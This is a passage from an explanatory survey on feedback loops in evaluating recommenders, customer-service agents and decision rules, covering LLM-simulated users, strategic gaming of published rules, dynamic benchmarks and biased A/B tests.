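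An even mix of history and gardening does better, scoring 5 by the user's starting tastes and 5.5 by the uninfluenced ones. But this yardstick also counts the tastes the user would have developed with the gossip recommender. If the user would then rate gossip 9 and history and gardening 2 each, the mix scores 2 by those tastes, less than the 4.3 for having no recommender. The yardstick can therefore rule out a recommender that suits both the starting and uninfluenced tastes because of tastes the user may never develop.

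More realistic simulated users would not resolve these disagreements, which arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that everyone's tastes, and how they change, are fully known. Developers therefore have to choose a yardstick on other grounds, and they should do so before they see the results. Otherwise they may be able to find one by which their own system wins, as in the example of the three recommenders.

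## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Testing a recommender on simulated users is informative only if those users react as people would. Some of the most detailed comparisons between simulated and real users come from customer service, where a conversation takes minutes and has a clear goal. The results also matter for recommender simulators such as RecLoop and PsyBer-Agent, which use language models in a similar way.

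### How a language model plays a customer

τ-bench tests AI agents that serve the customers of an online shop or an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works. Each of its 165 tasks has an instruction that only the customer sees. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but wants to exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. One language model receives this instruction and writes the customer's messages. The agent, a second language model, has to find out what the customer wants, look up the orders, follow the shop's policies and make the changes.

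At the end of each task, a program checks whether the database is in the one state that counts as correct and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for. The agent's score is the share of tasks that pass. This is a closed-loop test, because each message from the agent affects the customer's next one. But every task starts from a fresh database, so bad service in one task doesn't make a customer angrier in a later one or lead them to go elsewhere.

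An agent's score indicates how well it would serve real people only if simulated customers make the tasks about as hard as real ones would, and if the final check agrees with what customers regard as good service. Agents can still be ranked correctly if simulated customers raise every score by the same amount, such as ten points. The ranking could be wrong if they help some agents more than others, for example by volunteering details that a careless agent forgets to ask for.

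### 451 people replace the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information customers give at once, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react to problems. For each feature of behaviour, with a value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

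100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A polite expression such as "please" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part of the index compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares language models' and people's ratings of the same conversations.

The table shows some of the results. The first row compares groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic upper limit.

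| Customer | Style | Information | Questions and doubt | Reactions | Agent's success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 98 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 97 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 87 | 75 | 88 | 88 | 74 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 89 | 68 | 77 | 89 | 74 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 77 | 73 | 88 | 83 | 72 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 74 | 56 | 44 | 91 | 69 | 61.9 |
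| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 67 | 49 | 45 | 90 | 75 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. Scores tended to rise with general ability only in the GPT series. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 (59.2) scored below Claude 3 Haiku (61.8).

The simulated customers were mostly too easy to serve. Real customers used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person asked for identification gave only a name and postcode, later had to correct the name, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and finished in three turns. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar difference when 146 people and a set of simulated users asked for help with plans such as trips and recipes. People usually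 worked out a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar drop in another study as a sign that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. But Zhou and colleagues think their four models had trouble following the task instructions, and all four had a lower index than DeepSeek-V3.1. So a low success rate is not enough to show that a simulator is realistic.

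A high index doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will predict an agent's success rate accurately. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but predicted the agent's success slightly better. The index weights its six parts equally, so a developer who only needs the success rate should look only at the part that covers it.

τ-bench's final check also disagreed with the people playing the customers. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and considered 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. People may have missed some errors, since a customer can't see the shop's database. But the check can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, and the customers' ratings of service quality were almost the same whether the agent passed or failed.

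The human baseline also has weaknesses. Participants were acting out a request rather than trying to get their own money back. The researchers also kept only conversations that GPT-5 judged to be good role-play. This probably removed some confused or careless customers, and if so, the true gap between people and simulators would be larger than reported.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran it on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks, changing only the simulator. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company comparing its agent's score with a competitor's could therefore see a nine-point gap that came entirely from the choice of simulator.

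To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the customer and the agent. They then chose three tasks at each of six levels, from no successes to five, so the simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% by design. With Americans as the customers, the success rate was 45.2%. Averaged across the six levels, the success rates with simulated and American customers differed by 15.1 percentage points.

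This error varied across groups of customers. It was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. That difference remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone caused it. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

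Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. In samples of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the real ones and 40.0% of the simulated ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's handling of orders, even though real customers more often need help explaining what they want.

### Which way does the error run?

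The two studies seem to disagree about the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look better than they are, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. On tasks where their agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

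Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Across these two levels, the errors average 25.9 points in size but mostly cancel, so the average success rate is 30% with simulated customers and 34.9% with people. Zhou and colleagues report overall success rates, which would hide such a pattern.

Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to choose their tasks and to measure the simulated success rate, which can also produce errors in both directions. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. The agent therefore probably failed some of the "0%" tasks by chance, and would sometimes have succeeded at them in new simulated conversations too. Its five successes on some other tasks were probably also partly luck. When Seshadri and colleagues ran the 18 tasks again, asking the simulated customers to be less polite, 11 moved to a different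 level. They attribute this to the new instruction, but chance could explain some of it.

The evidence that simulated customers are too easy on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too hard on difficult tasks. New simulated runs of the same 18 tasks would show how much of the second effect is real.

Changing the simulator's instructions has not reliably fixed either problem. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customers Indian names and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but a similar change for Kenya increased it by 8.6. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but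 it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### A browsing setting that changes tastes

Simulated users of recommender systems often have separate settings for what they like and how long they browse. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the browsing setting also affects preferences. They tested two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, both running on GPT-4o mini, by raising the setting for browsing time and leaving the users' tastes unchanged. Each simulated user saw up to five pages, each with four films or CDs, with the most suitable items first.

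The simulated users browsed more pages, as intended, but they also accepted items further from their stated tastes, even when they saw the same page. Real users show no sign of this. In the film data, people who rated more films gave lower ratings on average (a Kendall correlation of −0.37), although the correlation for CDs was much weaker (−0.07).

The table shows Agent4Rec's average satisfaction with film recommendations, on a scale of 1 to 10.

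| Share of suitable films in the list | Short browsing | Long browsing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| 25% | 3.15 | 6.99 |
| 10% | 3.06 | 6.51 |

Simulated users who browsed for a long time gave a list with 10% suitable films twice the satisfaction score that short-browsing users gave a list with 50%. Within each group, satisfaction still fell as the lists got worse, so a developer who tested two recommenders on identical users could rank them correctly. But short-browsing users' scores barely differed between good and bad lists. Two companies that assumed different browsing habits could not compare their satisfaction scores.

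Kim and colleagues propose giving the simulator a personal standard for each page, based on how often the user's five favourite categories appeared in past sessions. A program labels each page as above, near or below that standard, and two poor pages in a row force the user to leave. This reduced the excess browsing and the inflated satisfaction. But much of the improvement follows from the rule about leaving, so it doesn't show that the language model has learned to keep the settings apart.

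### Adding a daily life

In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic by giving them daily lives. Their simulator, ContextSim, generates a schedule of activities for each user, along with places, moods and budgets, and works out when the user would look for a recommendation. For example, a user about to travel might look for luggage. The simulator runs on Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained to explain real users' past choices.

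The schedules had a large effect on when simulated users were active but a small effect on what they liked. With film data, adding the full context raised the correlation between simulated and real activity at different times of day from 0.23 to 0.94. The typical error in predicted ratings fell only from 0.49 to 0.45 stars.

Bougie and colleagues also compared ContextSim with the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. Its predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated better with the real results than those of three other simulators. When they deployed a recommender with settings chosen using ContextSim, people liked 6.12 items on average, compared with 5.52 for settings chosen with a standard offline score, but they give no margins of error. These comparisons with real behavior are stronger evidence than their human-likeness scores, which came from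 GPT-4o. However, page visits and likes measure engagement, so they can't show whether the recommendations were good for people.

### Four standards of validity

These studies use "realistic" to mean several different things. A simulated user could meet any one of the following standards and still fail the others.

| Standard | What a tester compares | Tested against real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | The simulated and real next message in the same conversation | Yes |
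| Population averages | How often simulated and real users do something | Yes |
| Ranking systems | The order in which simulated and real users place several systems | Yes, in a few settings |
| Change over months | How simulated and real users' behaviour develops under each system | Not in any of the studies described here |

A simulator can write fairly realistic single replies but still produce conversations that a classifier easily distinguishes from real ones. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 87,677 support chats from a telecoms company. They then trained a classifier to tell real text from simulated text, where 50% accuracy would mean it could not tell them apart. For single replies, the classifier's accuracy was 64% against the best small model and 93% against GPT-4o mini, which was given instructions but not trained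 on the chats. For whole conversations, it was at least 98% against every model. The simulator also played the support agent in those conversations, so some of the clues may have come from that side. But human judges found the best small model's conversations about as realistic as real ones, which suggests that people can miss differences that a program can detect.

Simulated users should also respond to changes in the system's behaviour as real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. People objected in 20.5% of their replies after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator objected 27.1% of the time in both cases, because its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. A test with this simulator could miss an important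 reason why flattery works on people. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to people's behaviour, so developers need to check each simulator separately.

Simulated users can match real users on average for the wrong reason. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users who were asking agents to build things such as web apps and games. One fault made users stop too early. The unaltered simulated users talked for longer than real people, so this fault brought the average length closer to the real one and improved some scores. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed.

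They also tested six simulators, some with newer models than the τ-bench studies used, on 351 real sessions. The table gives the simulators' scores out of 100 for ranking nine agents, matching average behaviour, and keeping to each original user's goals, requirements and manner.

| Simulator and model | Ranking agents | Average behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
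| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best on all three measures. SimulatorArena's ranking of the agents was closest to the ranking from real users' reactions, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, so it reversed 6 of the 36 pairs of agents. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest for average behaviour but reversed 10 pairs. With only nine agents, the difference between 6 and 10 reversed pairs could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified both the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias it has could make the simulated rankings look closer to the real one than they are.

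One pair of conversations shows how a ranking can go wrong. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner and called both results "perfect", even though one agent delivered the images and the other delivered only instructions for making them with another program.

For feedback loops, the most important standard is that simulated users change over months as real ones do, and meeting the other standards is little evidence of meeting this one. Suppose two simulated users both click on 20% of the gardening films they see. Each film raises the first user's chance of clicking by 1% of its current value and lowers the second user's by the same proportion. After one film, their chances are 20.2% and 19.8%, and a tester would need roughly 150,000 replies from each to detect the difference reliably. After 100 films, their chances are 54% and 7%. A recommender that shows mostly gardening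 films would look excellent with the first user and terrible with the second.

Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that longer simulations may need to model lasting changes in users' preferences, especially if developers use them to train systems that influence people over time. The studies of τ-bench can't show whether simulated users change as real ones do, because each conversation is independent of the others. A direct test would follow real people for months under at least two systems, give the simulator only what was known about them at the start, and check whether it predicts how their behaviour diverges between systems.

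## What happens when people adapt to the rule or to the benchmark?

Some people change their behaviour on purpose once they know what a decision system rewards. Developers do the same when a benchmark ranks their models. A measure that worked on past data can then stop working because people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

### A game with a published pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit children who will do well. Success at school correlates with the number of books in the home, so a model could use that number to choose pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chance of admission.

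Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. The first, "Jury", publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people. The second, "Contestant", stands for the applicants. An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Jury wants its decision to match what the applicant deserved on the original features x. It therefore needs a rule that works after everyone has responded, which makes the game a special case of performative prediction, with a distribution map that follows from the applicants' costs.

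Suppose a school has 100 applicants, one at each score from 0 to 99, and wants the 40 who score 60 or more. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each added point takes effort worth 0.1. Assume that applicants who would just break even make the effort, so each will add up to 10 points to pass. If the school publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone from 50 to 59 raises their score to 60, and the school admits ten people it did not want. If it publishes a mark of 70, everyone in the 60s raises their score to 70, but those below 60 would need more than 10 points and don't try. The school admits exactly the 40 it wanted.

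But qualified applicants in the 60s now have to spend money to game the test. The applicant at 60 spends 1, the full value of passing, and the ten in the 60s together spend 5.5, the same amount that the ten unqualified applicants in the 50s spent under the lower mark. The school also rejects any applicant in the 60s who refuses to game the test or can't afford to, like the poorer student in the college-admissions simulator.

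A test on old scores would favour the wrong mark, because a mark of 60 makes no errors on those scores and a mark of 70 makes ten. But if a share s of applicants at each score are willing to raise their scores to meet the mark, a mark of 60 wrongly admits 10s people and a mark of 70 wrongly rejects 10(1 − s). Raising the mark from 60 to 70 therefore reduces errors only if more than half of applicants respond.

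For real rules with many features, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to approximate the best rule when the cost of changing features from x to y has the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), as with the price of additional books. They proved that for costs in general, even a good approximation is computationally intractable. Their method beat a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian website even when they had misjudged the cost of gaming, though they simulated the spammers' responses.

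The school could instead keep its pass mark secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information leaks and that outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies another danger in keeping a rule secret but designing it as if applicants knew it. Suppose the school sets a secret mark of 70 and applicants believe it is 68. Those in the 60s stop at 68 or 69, and the school rejects all ten, which undoes the whole correction.

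### Cheating and studying

Hardt and colleagues assume that raising a score never makes an applicant more qualified. That is true of unread books, but students can also raise their grades by studying, which can make them more qualified. In the example, if the ten applicants in the 50s reached 60 by learning the material, the school would have 50 qualified applicants, and a cutoff of 60 would admit all of them. Raising the cutoff to 70 would remove those ten applicants' reason to study.

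To tell studying from cheating, the school would need to know which students had raised their scores to 60 and compare their later results with those of students who had scored 60 all along. If the two groups did equally well, the first group had probably improved.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a case in which people gamed a survey to seem poorer. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. Gaming can make predictions more accurate if the people who find it easiest are the ones the institution is looking for.

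### How well do people respond?

The standard theory assumes that everyone finds the best response. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) calls it an open question how well this assumption matches reality, and newer work such as *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) still describes an idealised best response as the usual model.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested the assumption on 100 people in the United States. Each person advised a family member on how to divide ten hours among parts of a college application, such as a résumé and a cover letter. A chart showed the true weight of each part in an AI system's prediction. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

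| Rule on the chart | People who found a best answer |
|---|---|
| Two parts with similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four parts with similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two parts with unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four parts with unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. The task was hypothetical, and people with more at stake might try harder or seek advice. But the results suggest that people don't necessarily respond perfectly to a rule just because it is published.

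Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can also leave an institution worse off than if applicants were perfectly rational, for instance if many qualified people misread the rule and stop just short of the pass mark.

Björkegren and colleagues ran a larger experiment in Kenya, where many lenders score people by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid rewards instead. The 1,557 participants let the app record their calls, texts and other activity. In some weeks, for example, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income.

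The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. Each cent offered per text led to about 25 more texts that week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. They then built a "strategy-robust" rule that minimises the error expected after people respond, which gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. For example, the standard rule for income subtracted 0.395 cents from the reward for each text sent, while the robust rule subtracted 0.107 cents.

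Chance decided which rule each participant faced and whether the app revealed it. The table shows the typical error in the rewards, in dollars.

| What the app guessed | Standard rule, secret | Standard rule, published | Robust rule, secret | Robust rule, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.24 | 3.87 | 3.23 | 3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity combined | 4.00 | 4.93 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

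In the combined results, publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The published robust rule's error was only 8% higher than the secret standard rule's, so a lender that had to explain its decisions might lose little accuracy.

The evidence for income alone is weak. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so neither rule could identify high earners well. Each income figure also comes from fewer than 100 weekly observations. The standard rule encouraged calls, and participants who saw it made about 12 more a week, but the standard error was 9. Björkegren and colleagues have since revised the study under the title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

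The Kenyan participants also differed in how easily they could game a rule. The researchers estimate that gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile than for someone at the 10th. A single pass mark can't correct for this, because a mark high enough to stop the people who are best at gaming it also rejects qualified people who are bad at it.

People adapt even when they know nothing about the rule except that an AI applies it. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, people rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. With a cut-off of 6 for a job, 27% of participants would have been hired only under AI assessment, though some may have crossed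 it by chance, since people's answers vary from one time to the next.

Participants apparently believed that an AI values analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked them to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition, the effect reversed. A company that tests a hiring model on interviews with human assessors could therefore misjudge the model's accuracy, even if the company never publishes the rule.

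### Benchmarks that add what models get wrong

Developers who compete on a fixed benchmark can learn its particular cases instead of the task. A dynamic benchmark is meant to prevent this by adding new cases that current models fail. On Dynabench, an online platform, people write examples that fool a model, developers add these to the training data for new models, and people then try to fool those.

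Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how long this process can keep producing better models. In their basic design, D is the distribution of all cases that matter. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers fit a model h_t to the current data D_t, with an error of at most ε.
2. Annotators find the cases in D that h_t gets wrong.
3. The next dataset D_{t+1} mixes the original data with the errors of every model so far.

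The final answer to each case is a majority vote of all the models. If ε were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so a majority vote of three models would always be right.

Suppose ε is 1% and the original data match D. The second model trains on a dataset in which half of the cases are the first model's errors. It can get up to 1% of this dataset wrong, so it fails on at most 2% of the first model's errors. Both models therefore fail on at most 2% of 1% of all cases, or 0.02%. Similar reasoning for the third model shows that the error of the vote is below 0.1%. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to ε², up to a constant factor.

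More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of mixing the data or weighting the votes, there are cases where the error stays at or above ε²/8. The difficulty is that a new model can forget what earlier rounds corrected. After 100 rounds, each old set of errors makes up only about 1% of the data, so a new model could get every example in one of those sets wrong and still meet the 1% standard.

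This is a worst-case result, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on two well-known datasets, one of photographs and one of sentence pairs. They kept only cases that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error still levelled off above zero, and on the photographs, runs that began badly continued to perform badly.

Wrong or arbitrary labels make matters worse. If more than a share ε of cases have random labels, every model will fail many of them, annotators will keep reporting them as errors, and these cases will eventually make up a large part of the benchmark. This would be a serious problem in lending. A careful borrower may default after losing a job, so a benchmark built from a lender's mistakes would include many defaults caused by bad luck.

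A layered design can reduce the error further, to about ε³. It runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier votes, and then takes a vote of the three results. This requires nine rounds of annotation, and each further layer triples the number. Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20 rounds. They also assume that annotators find every kind of error, so real benchmarks may progress more slowly.

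Renewing the test cases also makes scores harder to compare, since 80% on this year's cases may be a better result than 85% on last year's. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and similar systems, recommends keeping dated snapshots and rolling banks of test cases.

### A simulated market for benchmarks

Benchmark scores also influence customers and investors, whose money pays for the next models. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate this wider loop with six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month:

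1. Developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work.
2. The evaluator publishes scores, and developers revise their guesses about what each benchmark rewards.
3. Accidents may happen, and the media report on them and on the scores.
4. Consumers choose models, the regulator may intervene, and funders decide whom to support.

A benchmark score is a weighted average of the six abilities plus some noise. Consumers' satisfaction is also an average of these abilities, weighted by their own needs. On average, the 13 benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, so a developer that focuses on raising scores neglects other abilities that consumers want. The outcome of interest is the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matches best.

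Dave and colleagues tested whether hiding the benchmarks' questions would reduce this gap. They compared five mixes of public and private benchmarks. For each mix, they ran 10 simulations in which language models made the decisions of developers, funders and the regulator, and 50 in which fixed rules did. With language models, hiding the questions narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

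The gap can widen because the simulation assumes that a private test measures a slightly different mix of abilities from the public one. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 60 for knowledge. It would score 66 on a public medical test that is 70% knowledge and 30% reasoning. On a private version that weights the two equally, it would score 70, although it would be no more useful to doctors.

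When Dave and colleagues hid the tests but kept the weights the same, no benchmark's gap widened or narrowed consistently. In the runs with fixed rules, scoring the same finished models with the private weights reproduced 93% to 96% of the change. The result is therefore better evidence of what a private test measures than of whether secrecy stops developers from gaming it. Developers' behaviour still mattered, because they had built up the abilities that the benchmarks rewarded. Scoring the models' starting abilities instead gave the wrong direction of change for three benchmarks.

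The findings also depend on the researchers' choices. The gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in fixed-rule runs that started with a different set of benchmarks. Measuring satisfaction only among consumers who care most about safety reversed the direction for four of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast of real markets. It suggests that evaluators should check whether their public and private tests measure the same abilities.

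### What a renewed test set leaves out

In a dynamic benchmark, the choice of new cases depends on the models' mistakes, but the people in those cases do not respond to the models. A test set can therefore change every year without testing a system's effects on the world. Shirali and colleagues measure success by the error on a single distribution D, which stays the same whichever model performs best.

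This can miss errors that appear only after people learn the rule. In the school example, a pass mark of 60 makes no errors on applicants' original scores, so annotators who searched those records for failures would find none, however many rounds they ran. Yet the school would admit ten unqualified people as soon as it published the mark.

Adding records from after publication would reveal the problem with a mark of 60, but it would not show how well a mark of 70 would work. In the new records, the ten gamers and the one applicant who had honestly scored 60 would all have the same score, so a mark of 70 would appear to reject them all. The records also would not show applicants in the 60s raising their scores to 70, because they had no reason to do so while the mark was 60. The Kenyan experiment avoided this problem by letting participants respond to the particular rule that would be applied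 to them.

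## What can experiments on live users measure?

An experiment on live users records how people respond instead of assuming it. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to the present system (the control) or a new one (the treatment), then compares the two groups' average results. Suppose 100,000 users get each version of a recommender, and 10.0% click with the old version and 10.5% with the new one. The estimated effect is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Because users were assigned at random, a holiday or a recession affects both groups alike.

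But the company wants to know how many more people would click if everyone had the new system than if everyone had the old one. The test measures this only if one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. The lender that offered slightly larger loans to half of its customers and slightly smaller ones to the rest relied on the same assumption.

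Feedback loops often bias A/B tests of recommenders. Part of what a test should measure is a recommender's effect on its own later data, but its effect on the other recommender's data distorts the comparison. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this distortion "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

### Two recommenders that learn from each other

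A hypothetical video site shows one film a day to each of 1,000 users. They click on 10% of the history films they are shown and 20% of the gardening films, but the site has only a log of 100 showings of history films, with 10 clicks, and 10 showings of gardening films, which by chance got none. A greedy recommender always shows the kind of film with the higher recorded click rate. An exploring recommender does the same for 90% of users and picks a kind at random for the rest.

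On its own, the greedy recommender would show history films forever and get a click rate of 10%. The exploring one would show gardening films to about 50 people on the first day, find that those people click more often, and soon reach 19.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points higher.

In an ordinary A/B test, both recommenders train on the pooled log. On the first day, the exploring recommender shows gardening films to about 25 people, and five of them click. The recorded click rate for gardening rises to 5 in 35, or 14%, so from the second day the greedy recommender shows gardening films to all its users. Its click rate is then 20%, against 19.5% for the exploring recommender, and it wrongly wins the test. The mistake might not show immediately after launch, because the greedy recommender would keep the log from the test. It would start to matter once the site added a new kind of film and nobody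 explored it.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that for a broad class of algorithms, a test in which two algorithms share data can rank the worse one higher. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected loss relative to always showing the best item grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, that loss stays below a constant. The shared-data test still ranks the two algorithms correctly if the worse one performs worse because it explores too much. The proofs assume that each item's click rate never changes.

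They also propose a warning sign for tests in which a company raises a new version's share of users in steps, as companies often do. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner's share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong version. With half of its users on each recommender, the video site would average about 19.4% over four weeks. With 99% on the greedy one, it would take about 20 days to discover from the few users left on the exploring one that gardening films are popular, and the average would be about 13%.

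Brennan and colleagues found some evidence of this bias in a test on a recommender system with millions of users, in which whole countries got either the old version or a new one that promoted recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in countries with the old version, and it rose more where tastes overlapped more with those in countries that got the new version. This fits the theory, though the researchers concede that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

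A shared log can also mislead a recommender that has less information about users than its rival. If one version shows gardening films mainly to people with gardens, the other version, which has no data on who has a garden, may predict that everyone will like them. In a simulation of this kind of problem, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) found that one recommender's errors persisted when the recommenders trained on a shared log. Separate logs corrected the errors but left each recommender with less data.

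### What the remedies cost

Brennan and colleagues compare the remedies with a simple model. Leaving aside the size of the catalogue, user i's outcome under algorithm z_i is

Y_i = β_{z_i} + Σ_j w_ij γ_{z_i z_j}

Here β is what the algorithm achieves without other users' data, w_ij is how much user j's behaviour informs the recommendations for user i, and γ is the value of the data that j's algorithm generates. Suppose the weights for each user add up to 1 and the two algorithms have the same β. Data from the new algorithm add 6 points to either algorithm's click rate, and data from the old one add 2. The true effect of a full launch is then 4 points.

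| Design | Gain from data, new | Gain from data, old | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch of each (the truth) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A/B test with pooled data | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A/B test with separate data | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Randomised groups, with 75% of learning inside groups | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Keeping each algorithm's data separate stops the algorithms from learning from each other, but each then learns from only half of the users, so the test misses half of the benefit. In this example, assigning each group of similar users to a single algorithm works better as long as more than half of the learning happens within groups. Another design divides the films as well as the users, which leaves each algorithm with a smaller catalogue.

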